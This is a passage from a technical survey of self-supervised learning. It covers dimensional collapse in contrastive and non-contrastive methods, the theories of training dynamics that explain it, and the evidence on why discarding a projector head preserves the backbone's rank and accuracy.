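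A linear function can't undo the random shrinking. The class-relevant numbers are identical in both views, but the others have a correlation of only 0.75 between views, so a linear network with few output coordinates gets a lower loss by encoding the relevant ones. A nonlinear network can recover each shrunken number's original value exactly by taking its sign. All the numbers are then equally stable across views, and encoding the class-relevant ones gives no lower loss than encoding the others.

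The problem arises more generally when augmentations are disjoint, meaning that no two inputs can produce the same view. One can then take a good solution and give each input the outputs that belonged to another. Views of the same input remain as close as before and the overall distribution is unchanged, but the outputs no longer match the classes. Saunshi and colleagues prove that for any solution f there is another with a loss at least as low and a binary classification error close to one half, provided the output dimension is small relative to the number of inputs. Any guarantee based only on the augmentations, the loss and the output dimension is therefore vacuous in this setting.

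The spectral guarantee fails in this way too. When the augmentations of different inputs don't overlap, the graph splits into one piece per input. It can then be divided into k/2 parts without cutting any links, so ρ is zero and the bound α/ρ² gives no useful limit.

To test whether ordinary augmentations overlap, Saunshi and colleagues trained a network on the 5,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs in each class to identify which photograph a new view came from. The network was right more than 99.5% of the time. They also prove that when the error is this low, many eigenvalues of the graph must be close to 1. For 5,000 photographs and an error of 0.5%, the 128 largest would all be above 0.98. The optimal 128-coordinate embedding under the spectral loss would then have 127 almost equal variances, which is far from dimensional collapse.

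This test doesn't settle whether the spectral theory applies to real images. HaoChen and colleagues' guarantee is about the graph of all possible photographs, and they expect the graph of a finite dataset to have almost no links between photographs. Identifying one of 5,000 photographs is also much easier than identifying one among all possible photographs.

Stronger evidence comes from comparing architectures. Saunshi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer on CIFAR-10. With SimCLR's full augmentations, the relation between loss and accuracy was similar for all three, but differed more when they removed cropping or flipping. They then made the augmentations disjoint by adding a few pseudorandom pixels to each image. The transformer and the MLP-Mixer reached much lower losses than the ResNet but classified close to chance, because they matched views by the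 added pixels. The ResNet did not rely on those pixels and still classified well. They measured all of this on unseen images, so overfitting can't explain the difference.

### Theories that include the architecture

HaoChen and Ma changed the spectral theory so that its predictions depend on which functions the network can compute. They count a cluster in the graph only if the network can "implement" it by outputting 1 on the cluster and 0 everywhere else. The cluster must also be minimal, which means that no function the network can compute splits it into well-separated parts.

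For example, suppose the data form four clusters at the corners of a square, and augmentation moves points slightly up or down. The graph has four separate clusters. A linear function that is constant within one cluster must ignore vertical position, so it has the same value on the cluster above or below. It can separate left from right but not top from bottom, which leaves two implementable clusters instead of four.

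HaoChen and Ma prove that the best linear probe has a squared error of at most roughly α/β when the graph has m minimal implementable clusters of equal size and the output has m coordinates. Here α is the probability that partners fall in different clusters, and β measures how well connected each cluster is with respect to the functions that the network can compute. The output needs only one coordinate per implementable cluster, even if the graph contains far more clusters. They warn that extra coordinates may not help, because a limited network can fill them with the wrong features and omit the right ones.

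Zaliaduonis and colleagues tested how architecture affects latent recovery. They generated data from points on a sphere in three dimensions and kept one latent coordinate fixed within each positive pair. When the data were the latents themselves, a general-purpose network trained with InfoNCE recovered them with an R² of only 0.06. Their corrected loss raised this to 0.63. An encoder designed to match the inverse of the generator reached 0.99 with ordinary InfoNCE. They could build such an encoder for four generators, and its R² was at least 0.88 for each. Architecture can therefore lead to the right solution when the loss doesn't, but the researchers built knowledge of the generator into the encoder, which nobody can do for photographs.

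One experiment on CIFAR-10 compared a ResNet-18, a vision transformer and a plain fully connected network, each with about 11 million parameters. The ResNet had the highest probe accuracy and the fully connected network the lowest under all three sets of augmentations. The gap was largest without cropping, so architecture mattered more when the augmentations gave less guidance.

These results still treat the trained network as a single function. HaoChen and Ma's theorem, for instance, limits which outputs p(f(x)) the network can produce, but it doesn't limit which part of the computation happens in f and which in p. To explain the projector, a theory would need separate assumptions about what the backbone and the projector can compute, or an account of how training changes each of them.

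## How training can collapse dimensions

Because the optimal loss leaves so much undetermined, researchers have also studied how gradient descent changes the weights. Most of this work looks at the output the loss is applied to, and it proposes several causes for the lost dimensions. In some, the weights along a direction shrink to zero and stay there, while in others the variance along a direction grows too slowly to be noticeable before training stops. A single plot of eigenvalues doesn't show which of these happened.

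### Strong augmentation in a linear network

Jing and colleagues began with the simplest possible network, u = Wx, which has a single weight matrix W and no normalisation. Augmentation adds random noise to the input x, and the loss is InfoNCE written with squared distances. If the learning rate is very small, the weights follow

dW/dt = WX, with X = Σ_data − Σ_aug

Σ_data is a weighted covariance of the differences between unrelated inputs, and Σ_aug is a weighted covariance of the differences between partners. The weights come from the softmax probabilities in the loss. Pushing unrelated embeddings apart stretches W along directions in which the data vary, and pulling partners together shrinks W along directions in which augmentation adds noise. X shows which effect is stronger in each direction.

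If X stays fixed, the solution is W(t) = W(0) exp(Xt). Suppose X has eigenvalues 0.2 and −0.2 and training runs until t = 20. The weights along the first eigenvector grow by a factor of exp(4), or about 55, while those along the second shrink by the same factor. If both directions started with equal variance in the embedding, the first now has almost 9 million times the variance of the second. Jing and colleagues proved that W loses rank in this way whenever a fixed X has a negative eigenvalue. They also simulated a 16 × 16 weight matrix with noise in 8 of the 16 input directions, and singular values of W vanished when the noise was strong.

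In real training X is not fixed, because the softmax probabilities depend on the embeddings and therefore on W, and this changes the conclusion. *What shapes the loss landscape of self-supervised learning?* (Ziyin, Lubana and colleagues, 2022) showed that InfoNCE causes no collapse in this linear setting, however strong the augmentation.

Their argument concerns the loss when W is close to zero. Along a direction with weight w, where the data have variance a and the noise has variance c, pulling partners together adds cw² to the loss. Pushing unrelated views apart subtracts (a + c)w², because noise also helps to separate them. The noise terms cancel, leaving −aw², so the loss falls as w moves away from zero. The same cancellation occurs in X. Once a direction contributes almost nothing to the embedding, the softmax probabilities no longer depend on it. If it also varies independently of the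 others, its entry in X becomes proportional to a, which is positive, so a direction that starts to decay would eventually stop.

This may explain why the two papers disagree. In their simulation, Jing and colleagues use the same data covariance at every noise strength, so the noise seems to affect only the pull between partners.

However, a direction that survives can still be very weak. For Gaussian data, Ziyin and colleagues' approximation of the loss gives w² = a/(2(a + c)²) at the optimum. With a = 1, w² is 0.5 without noise (c = 0) but about 0.004 when c = 10. Strong augmentation can therefore greatly lower the effective rank without removing any dimension completely. In a simulation with 32 dimensions, the smallest singular values fell as the noise increased but never reached zero.

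### What makes zero a minimum

Some additions to the linear model do cause permanent collapse. Weight decay of strength η adds ηw² to the loss, so with InfoNCE the weight w ends at zero in any direction whose data variance a is below η.

With normalisation, whether a direction survives depends on the other directions. Since a linear network can't give every output length 1, Ziyin and colleagues fixed only the average squared length. A direction then survives only if the share of its variance that comes from the data, a/(a + c), is less than 2/d below the average share for the surviving directions, where d is the number of surviving directions. If nine directions have a share of 0.9 and a tenth has a share of 0.5, the average is 0.86 and 2/d is 0.2. The cutoff is therefore 0.66, and the tenth direction collapses even though its data variance equals its noise variance. Without normalisation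 it would have survived. In simulations with normalised outputs, directions collapsed when the noise variance was still well below the data variance.

Ziyin and colleagues also name SimCLR's loss as a cause of collapse, but this is doubtful. They describe the loss as InfoNCE without the partner in the denominator, which leaves a small noise term of cw²/N uncancelled, where N is the number of training examples. But SimCLR's published formula includes the partner. Even if the partner were left out, a direction would collapse only if its noise variance were at least N times its data variance.

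In the unnormalised model, every local minimum has the highest rank that the loss allows. Points where additional directions are zero are saddle points. The gradient is zero there, but a small step along one of those directions lowers the loss. Gradient descent can spend a long time near these points. Ziyin and colleagues add that learning along a direction becomes extremely slow when the forces on it nearly balance.

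Collapse can also be useful when it removes a direction that is irrelevant to the task. To control it, they multiplied the repulsive part of InfoNCE by a factor β, so that the noise no longer cancels when β is below 1. With β = 0.5, a direction collapses once its noise variance is at least twice its data variance. They tested this on inputs with two coordinates, only one of which determined the quantity to predict. Noise on the irrelevant coordinate made it collapse and improved the predictions, but equal noise on both eventually removed the relevant one too and made the predictions worse.

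To check the theory on real networks, Ziyin and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR, then rescaled the last layer and plotted the loss. Stronger augmentation changed the shape of the loss around zero much as it does in the linear model. They kept the rest of the network fixed, so the test doesn't show how the layers would change together.

### Slow growth in networks with two layers

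Jing and colleagues doubted that strong augmentation alone could explain collapse in large networks, because that explanation depends on the network having limited capacity. So they looked for a cause that also works with weak augmentation, when every eigenvalue of X is positive, and found one in a network with two linear layers, u = W₂W₁x.

Two linear layers can compute nothing that a single layer can't, but they learn differently. During training the layers align, which means that the directions W₁ stretches most become the directions W₂ stretches most. Their singular values, which measure this stretching, then form pairs. For a pair σ₁ and σ₂,

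dσ₁/dt = g σ₁σ₂² and dσ₂/dt = g σ₂σ₁²

where g is the growth rate that X gives to that direction. If the two values start out equal, both follow dσ/dt = gσ³, so a value half as large grows an eighth as fast.

For example, let g = 0.2 for two directions, with singular values that start at 0.5 and 0.1. By t = 9, the larger has grown to about 1.58, while the smaller has grown only from 0.100 to 0.102. In a single-layer network, both would have grown by a factor of about 6. The embedding's standard deviation along a direction is proportional to σ₁σ₂, so the ratio between the two variances rises from 625 to about 58,000, even though the data and augmentations affect both directions equally.

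Jing and colleagues proved the growth equations for layers that have already aligned. Their theorem on alignment requires X to stay positive definite throughout training and the final singular values to be distinct. Its proof also assumes that the weights grow without limit, but shows only that they keep growing. Neither result gives exact low rank, since every singular value keeps increasing. The paper's conclusion that the embedding "becomes low-rank" therefore relies on simulations with 16 × 16 matrices, in which the smallest few singular values remained far below the rest. The evidence for deeper networks and for networks with ReLUs also comes from simulations. More dimensions collapsed as layers were added, and the results were similar with and without ReLUs between the layers.

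### Learning one dimension at a time

A single linear layer can also learn some directions much later than others. Simon, Knutins and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning*, solved the training of such a layer with a simplified Barlow Twins loss, which pushes the matrix of correlations between partners' embeddings towards the identity. They start from the matrix

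Γ = average of (x x′ᵀ + x′ xᵀ)/2

where x and x′ are the inputs of a positive pair. Its eigenvalues γⱼ measure how strongly partners agree along each eigenvector. If the weights begin in line with these eigenvectors, the loss separates into

Σⱼ (1 − γⱼ sⱼ²)²

where sⱼ is the size of the weights along direction j. The quantity γⱼsⱼ² is that direction's eigenvalue in the embedding's correlation matrix. It stays close to zero until about

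tⱼ = −log(γⱼ sⱼ(0)²) / (8γⱼ)

and then rises quickly to 1. Suppose that three directions start with eigenvalues of one millionth and have γ values of 1, 0.1 and 0.01. They appear at about t = 1.7, 17 and 173. If training stops at t = 50, the embedding has two dimensions, and at t = 300 it has all three. Its low rank at t = 50 is a matter of stopping time.

The same formula also allows permanent collapse. If γⱼ is negative, training drives sⱼ to its best value, zero. If γⱼ is exactly zero, sⱼ keeps its initial value. Noise added independently to each view can't make γⱼ negative on average, because Γ then equals the covariance of the clean data. Even strong noise of this kind therefore doesn't cause permanent collapse here, which agrees with Ziyin and colleagues' result for InfoNCE.

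Simon and colleagues derive only informally that small random weights soon line up with the eigenvectors. They also extend the solution to infinitely wide networks, whose training is linear in the weights. Many embeddings can reach zero loss under this objective, and gradient descent from small initial weights reaches the one in their solution.

A ResNet-50 with a projector, trained on the STL-10 image dataset from small initial weights, showed the same steps with the Barlow Twins, SimCLR and VICReg losses. Each fall in the loss came with a new dimension in the embedding. With standard initial weights and learning rates, the steps were less clean, but the eigenvalues still formed two bands and moved from the low band to the high band during training, sometimes a few at a time. Simon and colleagues did not immediately find such steps with BYOL.

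The backbone's hidden layers gained dimensions at the same moments as the embedding, although the theory does not cover hidden layers. The theory also predicts the embeddings only partly, since a version fitted to the trained network captured a little over half of the space spanned by its actual 50-dimensional embeddings.

Other measurements suggest that longer training alone does not always raise the rank. *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) tracked effective rank during training, with five runs per setting. Models with neither negatives nor a regulariser stayed at low rank. Contrastive models started at a higher rank, but it did not settle. An explicit regulariser kept the rank up, except in one setting where a mean-squared-error term outweighed it.

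### Methods with a stop-gradient

BYOL and SimSiam have no negatives to push embeddings apart, so their collapse needs a separate explanation. In *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021) analysed a linear version in which a predictor maps the student's output to the teacher's. Without the stop-gradient, the network can lower its error by shrinking both outputs, and they proved that, under a mild condition, its weights go to zero. The same happens if the predictor is removed.

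With both parts in place, each direction can either grow or collapse. Tian and colleagues assumed data that vary equally in all directions, noise of variance c and a symmetric predictor matrix. Under a further condition, the predictor's eigenvectors line up with those of its input, and each direction then evolves separately. Weight decay η gradually ties the encoder's strength along a direction to the predictor's strength q. For SimSiam, q then follows

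dq/dt = q²[1 − (1 + c)q] − ηq

With c = 1 and η = 0.1, the right-hand side is zero at q = 0, 0.138 and 0.362. If q starts below 0.138, it shrinks to zero, and if it starts above, it moves to 0.362. Some directions can therefore collapse while others grow in the same network. If η exceeds 0.125, every direction collapses. In a BYOL model trained on STL-10, some eigenvalues grew while others shrank towards zero.

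An experiment by Tian and colleagues supports the idea of a threshold. They replaced the trained predictor with one computed directly from the eigenvalues of its input, which reached 76.8% accuracy on STL-10. When they first subtracted a constant from the eigenvalues, leaving weak directions with no predictor strength, accuracy fell to about 47% and varied widely between runs. Alternating these updates with ordinary gradient steps raised accuracy back to 75%, which suggests that gradient descent could still recover the neglected directions.

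Wen and Li (2022), in *The Mechanism of Prediction Head in Non-contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, object that this theory focuses on the predictor's final state. They trained linear predictors that started as the identity matrix. The off-diagonal entries rose and then fell, and in many cases the predictor returned close to the identity. Yet keeping it at the identity throughout training gave much worse features, so what it does in the middle of training must matter. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the predictor also didn't become symmetric, although Tian and colleagues assume that it does.

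Wen and Li's own model has a nonlinear network and data with one strong and one weak feature. Without a trained predictor, every neuron learns the strong feature, so all output coordinates become almost perfectly correlated. With a trained predictor and two neurons, one learns the strong feature and the other the weak one. The predictor passes the strong feature from the first neuron to the second neuron's output, so training pushes the second neuron less towards learning that feature itself. The stop-gradient and the output normalisation then turn the passed-on feature into a stronger signal for learning the weak one. Both the collapsed and the uncollapsed network come close to the lowest possible loss, so which one results depends on the course of training.

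The two theories disagree about how fast the predictor should learn. Tian and colleagues find that a faster predictor makes collapse less likely, up to a point, whereas Wen and Li's theorem requires the predictor to learn more slowly than the encoder. Wen and Li suspect that equal rates would also work under different assumptions about the noise. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) removes the encoder and lets the embeddings move freely. In this model too, combining a stop-gradient with a shared projection head allows solutions in which classes stay separate.

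### "Drive vs. Decay" in predictive architectures

A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, works like BYOL but hides part of the input. An encoder processes the visible part, and a predictor estimates what a slowly updated copy of the encoder outputs for the hidden part or the full input. These models have no projector to discard, so the loss applies to the same kind of output that users keep.

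De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Drive vs. Decay*, asked when such an encoder can leave the collapsed state W = 0. In their linear model, the match between the visible part and the target drives the weights up along each direction, while the penalty on large predictions makes them decay. A direction escapes collapse if its ratio μ of drive to decay is greater than 1.

If the predictor multiplies a direction by a number q, the drive is proportional to q and the decay to q², so μ = k/q, where k measures how much of the target's variation the visible part preserves. If k = 0.5, the direction grows when q = 0.4, because μ = 1.25, and decays when q = 1, because μ = 0.5. Large initial predictor weights can therefore cause collapse. In this model, the speed of the slow copy affects how quickly a direction grows or decays, but not which happens.

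The number of directions with μ above 1 is an upper limit on how many can grow out of the collapsed state. De Melo Costa and colleagues compared a version of this count with effective rank, measured with RankMe's formula, in 810 runs on three tabular datasets. The correlation was 0.91 on two of them and 0.62 on the third, where several leading eigenvalues were nearly equal. Training loss was a poor indicator of collapse. In one group of runs, the loss reached 0.000 while the average effective rank fell from 7.1 to 4.2.

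They then designed a transformer predictor, ResidualPred, that starts close to the identity, and tested it in short ImageNet runs against SIGReg, LeJEPA's regulariser.

| Model | Effective rank | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard JEPA | 107.2 | 25.2% |
| With SIGReg | 185.6 | 29.2% |
| With ResidualPred | 188.5 | 31.7% |
| With both | 206.7 | 32.2% |

SIGReg and ResidualPred raised the effective rank by almost the same amount, but ResidualPred's accuracy was 2.5 points higher, so rank doesn't account for the whole gain. The theory also only partly explains these results. An estimate of the ratio at the start of training did not distinguish ResidualPred from the standard predictor, and ResidualPred collapsed when its weights were frozen at their starting values. ResidualPred's advantage shrank when training lasted three times as long, as one would expect if part of the benefit were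 faster learning.

### Large learning rates

All the equations so far assume very small steps. *Semi-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Orthonormal Prototypes* (Li, Nguyen and Pimentel-Alarcón, 2025) proposes that large steps cause collapse. It notes that InfoNCE with cosine similarity has zero gradient when all embeddings lie on one line, so the loss does not move a network away once it lands exactly there. Ziyin and colleagues had also suggested large learning rates as a possible cause, because large steps and small batches can lead training towards saddle points, but they did not test this.

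Li and colleagues placed 50 random points in 50 dimensions, treated each as a positive pair that had already merged, and moved the points by gradient descent with a temperature of 0.1. At learning rates of 0.01 and 0.1, the points spread out over many dimensions. At a rate of 1, they collapsed onto a line because the repulsion between points overshot and shifted them all in a similar direction.

The paper also derives an upper limit on how far the average embedding can move in one step. This limit is tightest when the learning rate is half the temperature. For embeddings of length 1 and many negatives, the paper recommends a learning rate between 0.025 and 0.075 at this temperature. The limit can't prove the paper's claim that training outside this range inevitably collapses, because the actual movement may be smaller than the limit.

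The simulation also moves the embeddings directly, whereas real training changes weights that all images share. So the simulation's learning rates can't be compared with SimCLR's. Jing and colleagues trained their ImageNet model at a rate of 4.8 with LARS, an optimiser that rescales the step for each layer. Their model lost only some of its dimensions, a much milder effect than collapse onto a line.

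### Telling slow collapse from permanent collapse

Most of these explanations come from linear models, and several hold fixed something that changes in practice, such as X in Jing and colleagues' theorem or the predictor in the analysis of JEPAs. They can still guide experiments because they predict that different remedies will work.

| Proposed cause | What happens to an affected direction | What should restore it |
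|---|---|---|
| Noise stronger than data, with X fixed (Jing and colleagues) | shrinks to zero | weaker augmentation |
| Weight decay or normalisation (Ziyin and colleagues) | is zero at the minimum | less weight decay, or weaker augmentation |
| Interaction between layers (Jing and colleagues) | grows very slowly | longer training |
| Weak agreement between partners (Simon and colleagues) | appears late | longer training |
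| Weak start with a stop-gradient (Tian and colleagues) | shrinks to zero | less weight decay, or a faster predictor |
| Neurons all learning the strong feature (Wen and Li) | never appears | a trained predictor |
| Large predictor weights (De Melo Costa and colleagues) | shrinks to zero | smaller initial predictor weights |
| Overshooting (Li and colleagues) | gets stuck at zero | a lower learning rate |

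These predictions are hard to turn into general advice. For example, weight decay promotes collapse in Ziyin and colleagues' model, but in Tian and colleagues' experiments, BYOL reached 74.5% accuracy on STL-10 with a small amount of weight decay and 70.6% without it. Manna and colleagues also report less dimensional collapse in contrastive models without a projector when they regularised only the last layer's weights.

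One could test whether a collapse is slow or permanent by continuing to train a finished SimCLR model at a constant learning rate and recording the embedding's eigenvalues on a logarithmic scale. If an eigenvalue rises, even if only from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶, the network is learning that direction, whereas if it keeps falling, training is removing it.

A flat line would be ambiguous, because training may not push a direction with exactly zero variance either way. *Self-Supervised Collapse Prevention with Score-Based Entropy Maximization* (2026) proves this for a regulariser designed to spread embeddings out. Under simplifying assumptions, the regulariser amplifies directions with a little variance, but its average push along directions with exactly zero variance is zero.

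The experiment should therefore also add a little variance along the collapsed directions, by changing the projector's last layer, and then resume training. If those directions were only slow to learn, or if the network was stuck at a saddle point, even a tiny addition should grow. If weight decay or normalisation makes zero a minimum, small additions should shrink back to zero. If there is a threshold like the one in Tian and colleagues' model, additions below it would shrink and larger ones would grow. Repeating the test from the same checkpoint with weaker augmentation, no weight decay or a lower learning rate would show which of these factors matters.

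Simon and colleagues tracked eigenvalues throughout training on STL-10, but they did not restart collapsed directions in this way. Jing and colleagues published a SimCLR spectrum from the end of a 100-epoch run. The learning rate had been falling for most of that run, so the spectrum fits either account.

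## Whether the projector protects the backbone's rank

The collapse mechanisms described so far act on the output that the loss uses, so the projector may simply keep collapse away from the backbone. If training collapses whichever layer is closest to the loss, the projector would lose dimensions instead of the backbone, and discarding it would leave a representation with most of its dimensions intact. Chaudhry similarly calls the projector a "sacrificial" set of layers that protects the backbone. If this is the whole explanation, any other way of keeping the representation's rank high should work about as well as a projector.

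### Low-rank backbones without a projector

*Understanding and Improving the Role of Projection Head in Self-Supervised Learning* (Gupta, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2022) compares ResNet-50 backbones trained with no projector, a linear one and a nonlinear one, using SimCLR on three smaller datasets and SimSiam on ImageNet. The representation never reached its full rank of 2,048, but its rank was higher with a linear projector than with none, and highest with a nonlinear one. The embedding's rank fell in the same order. The difference between the two ranks was 0 without a projector (the representation and the embedding are then the same vector), 1,173 with a linear projector and 1,307 with a nonlinear one. Probe accuracy also rose from no projector to linear to nonlinear.

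Gupta and colleagues suggest that this difference in rank may be the main reason why the representation generalises better than the embedding. But the embeddings of their SimCLR models had only 128 coordinates, which limited their rank to 128, so the difference mostly reflects the rank of the representation. The three configurations fall in the same order by rank and by accuracy, but this could be a coincidence and can't show that rank causes accuracy.

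A second experiment tested the part of r that a linear projector discards. If the projector multiplies r by a matrix A, r can be split into two perpendicular parts, one of which A maps to zero. Changing that part has no effect on the embedding or the loss. Yet a linear probe on the discarded part alone was more accurate than a probe on the embedding on every dataset except ImageNet, where it was still well above chance. Size explains some of this, because the discarded part had at least 1,920 dimensions and the embedding only 128, whereas on ImageNet the embedding had 2,048. Still, the backbone clearly holds class information in directions that the finished projector discards.

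### Applying the loss to a slice of the representation

Jing and colleagues used their result about aligned layers to design a substitute for the projector. Any linear projector can be written as W = USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S is diagonal. V is unnecessary because the backbone's trainable last layer can rotate its output to match any V. U is also unnecessary because it only rotates the embedding, which doesn't affect InfoNCE. They expected training to make the remaining factor, S, low-rank anyway, so they fixed its first d₀ diagonal entries at one and the rest at zero.

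The resulting method, DirectCLR, needs no separate projector. It applies InfoNCE to the first d₀ coordinates of the representation and leaves out the others, which still learn because of the backbone's residual connections. Apart from a final ReLU, the last block of a ResNet computes

r = h + B(h)

where h is the block's input and B stands for its convolutional layers. The loss sends a gradient only into the first d₀ coordinates of r. On its way back through B, this gradient spreads to all 2,048 channels of h. Training therefore improves every channel of h, and the residual connection adds those channels to r, including the coordinates that the loss never uses.

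On ImageNet, a linear probe reached 62.7% accuracy on the whole representation but only 47.9% on the slice, below the 51.5% for a model trained without a projector. The slice has to stay the same throughout training. When Jing and colleagues drew a new random set of coordinates at every step, so that no coordinate was permanently excluded from the loss, accuracy fell to 43.0%.

DirectCLR prevented collapse of the representation. It amounts to the fixed low-rank diagonal projector that slightly outperformed a learned linear one, so a linear projector can help without learning or rotating the representation. It helps by leaving some directions out of the loss. An orthogonal projector, which also sits between the backbone and the loss but leaves no directions out, hardly helped. An extra layer therefore protects the representation only if it can drop directions that the backbone keeps.

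Gupta and colleagues dispute that a fixed projector can beat a learned linear one. On TinyImageNet, a dataset of small images in 200 classes, their nearest-neighbour classifier reached 28.2% accuracy without a projector, 33.1% with DirectCLR, 32.9% with a fixed random projector and 38.4% with a learned one. However, they report the same 38.4% in their main comparison, where they describe the projector as nonlinear. If both entries come from the same model, the results don't contradict Jing and colleagues, who also found that a learned nonlinear projector beats DirectCLR.

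They also froze the projector from a finished SimCLR run and trained a new backbone beneath it. This gave 33.0%, no better than a random projector, so the benefit of training the projector doesn't come from its final weights. But updating the projector five times before each backbone update raised linear-probe accuracy on TinyImageNet from 50.6% to 51.7%.

### The backbone's last layer as a makeshift projector

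Manna and colleagues argue that when a ResNet has no separate projector, its last layer acts as one. That layer collapses as a projector's last layer would, but users keep its output.

The evidence comes from ResNets trained with SimCLR on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100. Without a projector, the singular values of the final layer's output fell sharply on all three datasets. The layer before the final one had almost the same spectrum with and without a projector. In models with a projector, the very small eigenvalues appeared at the projector's last layer instead. This is the most direct evidence that collapse occurs at the layer where the loss is applied, although the paper shows the spectra only as plots and reports no effective ranks.

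Barlow Twins without a projector collapsed even more than SimCLR without one, although its loss penalises correlated coordinates. Scale may explain some of this. Correlations stay the same when a coordinate shrinks, so two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 1 and 0.000001 avoid this penalty but look collapsed in the covariance matrix.

To find where the lost variance goes, Manna and colleagues treated the last two layers as plain matrices, without nonlinearities, normalisation or residual connections. Suppose a layer with weight matrix W receives inputs with covariance matrix Σ. Along a unit eigenvector p of the output's covariance matrix, the variance is

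λ = (Wᵀp)ᵀ Σ (Wᵀp)

The layer's output variance along the unit vector p is λ = pᵀWΣWᵀp, where W is the weight matrix and Σ is the input covariance. It lies between s_min‖Wᵀp‖² and s_max‖Wᵀp‖², where s_min and s_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of Σ. If the input varies in every direction, s_min is positive, so λ can be zero only if Wᵀp is zero. Exact collapse must then come from the layer's weights. For example, if the eigenvalues of Σ all lie between 0.5 and 2 and λ is one millionth, ‖Wᵀp‖² is at most two millionths.

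The trained networks partly matched this. Without a projector, some channels in the last part of the backbone had weights close to zero. But small channel weights are only one sign of collapse. A layer can also lose a dimension when all its weights are large. For example, two channels with identical weights produce identical outputs, which makes one eigenvalue zero.

Because real inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, small variance along an output direction can have several causes. The last layer may have small weights along that direction, it may depend on directions that the layer below hardly passes on, or the two layers together may depend on input directions with little variance. A collapsed output alone doesn't show which of these happened, so it doesn't prove that earlier layers have low rank.

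Manna and colleagues also state that such mismatches between layers occur even when the earlier weights and inputs are well conditioned, meaning none of their directions is much weaker than the others. Their own inequality rules this out, because a well-conditioned layer passes on every direction, so only small weights in the last layer could then cause the collapse. The analysis also does not explain why training shrinks those weights, which they leave to future work.

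### Restoring rank with a penalty on the weights

If collapse in the last layer is what makes training without a projector worse, preventing it should recover the lost accuracy. Manna and colleagues tested this by adding the penalty

0.1 × ‖WWᵀ − I‖²

to the loss, where W is the weight matrix of the last layer before the loss. The penalty is zero when the rows of W have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. All the singular values of W then equal 1, so the layer can't flatten any direction of its output.

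In *WERank*, Saheb Pasand, Moravej and colleagues (2024) had already proposed a similar penalty for every layer, reasoning that low rank in an early layer carries over to later ones. The table compares the two versions by nearest-neighbour accuracy in Manna and colleagues' experiments.

| Training with SimCLR | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No projector | 84.5% | 52.8% | 45.8% |
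| No projector, WERank | 84.9% | 52.6% | 44.7% |
| No projector, last-layer penalty | 85.1% | 53.1% | 46.8% |
| Projector | 86.1% | 56.3% | – |
| Projector, WERank | 86.5% | 56.8% | – |
| Projector, last-layer penalty | 86.3% | 57.5% | – |

In models without a projector, the last-layer penalty raised the representation's singular values across all dimensions on both CIFAR datasets. But it closed only 0.6 points of the 1.6-point accuracy gap on CIFAR-10, and 0.3 of the 3.5 points on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-100 it gained one point, which is hard to judge without a projector run for comparison. The paper doesn't report the variation between runs, and many of these differences are only a few tenths of a point. It also doesn't show whether the penalty raised the rank as much as a projector does, so lower rank could still explain some of the remaining gap.

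WERank did worse than the last-layer penalty in every comparison except CIFAR-10 with a projector. Manna and colleagues think that penalising every layer restricts the backbone too much, because useful features need unequal amounts of variance. They also use information theory to argue for their own penalty. They show that a layer with orthogonal rows preserves at least as much of the information shared by two views as a lower-rank layer reading from the same directions. But so would any full-rank layer reading from those directions, so the argument supports full rank rather than orthogonality.

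On CIFAR-100, the last-layer penalty helped more with a projector (1.2 points) than without one (0.3). With a projector, the penalty acts on the projector's output, which users discard. The larger gain is hard to reconcile with the idea that the projector helps by collapsing in the backbone's place, because the penalty discourages that collapse. The projector's hidden layer could still drop directions, but the paper doesn't test this.

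### How features fade from layer to layer

*Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning* (Xue, Gan and colleagues, 2024) explains the difference between the two outputs by how strongly each layer weights each feature. In their model, an input consists of independent features, and feature i equals +φᵢ or −φᵢ with equal probability. Augmentation randomizes the sign of feature i with probability αᵢ, then adds noise of variance σ² to every feature. The network is u = W₂W₁x, where W₁ is the backbone and W₂ is the projector. The loss is HaoChen and colleagues' spectral contrastive loss.

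This loss depends only on the product W₂W₁, but training also determines how that product is split between the two layers. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ constant. If this difference is zero at the start, both layers have the same singular values throughout training, and the singular values of the whole network are their squares. Among the solutions with the lowest loss, the one with the smallest weights has the same property.

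If the output has p coordinates, the trained network keeps the p features that stand out best from the augmentation and noise. The embedding gives each of them the weight

cᵢ = (1 − αᵢ)φᵢ / (φᵢ² + σ²)

and the representation gives it √cᵢ. Take two features with φ = 1 and no noise, where augmentation leaves the first alone and randomises the sign of the second with probability 0.75. The embedding's weights are 1 and 0.25, so its variances on unaltered inputs are 1 and 0.0625. The representation's weights are 1 and 0.5, and its variances are 1 and 0.25. The participation ratio is 1.12 for the embedding and 1.47 for the representation. The embedding looks more collapsed, although both layers contain both features.

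An ideal linear probe would do equally well on the representation and the embedding, but it might need more labelled examples on one of them. Xue and colleagues use a standard bound on the number needed, which grows with the squared ratio of the vectors' size to the margin between the classes. If the label depends on the disturbed feature, the squared ratio is 5 for the representation and 17 for the embedding. If the label depends on the undisturbed feature, it is 1.25 for the representation and 1.06 for the embedding, slightly favouring the embedding.

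The representation therefore has an advantage when the loss gives too little weight to the feature that a task needs. This can happen when augmentation disturbs the feature, when the feature is weak compared with the noise, or when it is very strong, since cᵢ shrinks again as φᵢ becomes large.

A nonlinear projector can drop a feature entirely while the backbone keeps it. Xue and colleagues showed this in a network that handles each feature separately. Its two layers, the backbone and the projector, each multiply the feature by a weight and output zero unless the result exceeds a threshold. When augmentation completely randomises a feature, removing it lowers the loss. Training therefore reduces the feature's weights in both layers and raises the thresholds until almost nothing gets past the projector. As the signal in the embedding fades, so does the gradient, and the backbone's weight stops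 shrinking before it reaches zero. They prove that this happens if the feature gets through both layers at the start and the projector's initial weight is small enough.

This is a concrete reason why the backbone retains information that the projector discards. Weight decay can undo the effect, because it keeps shrinking the backbone's weight after the gradient has vanished. Xue and colleagues expect this to matter little at the small weight decay values practitioners use.

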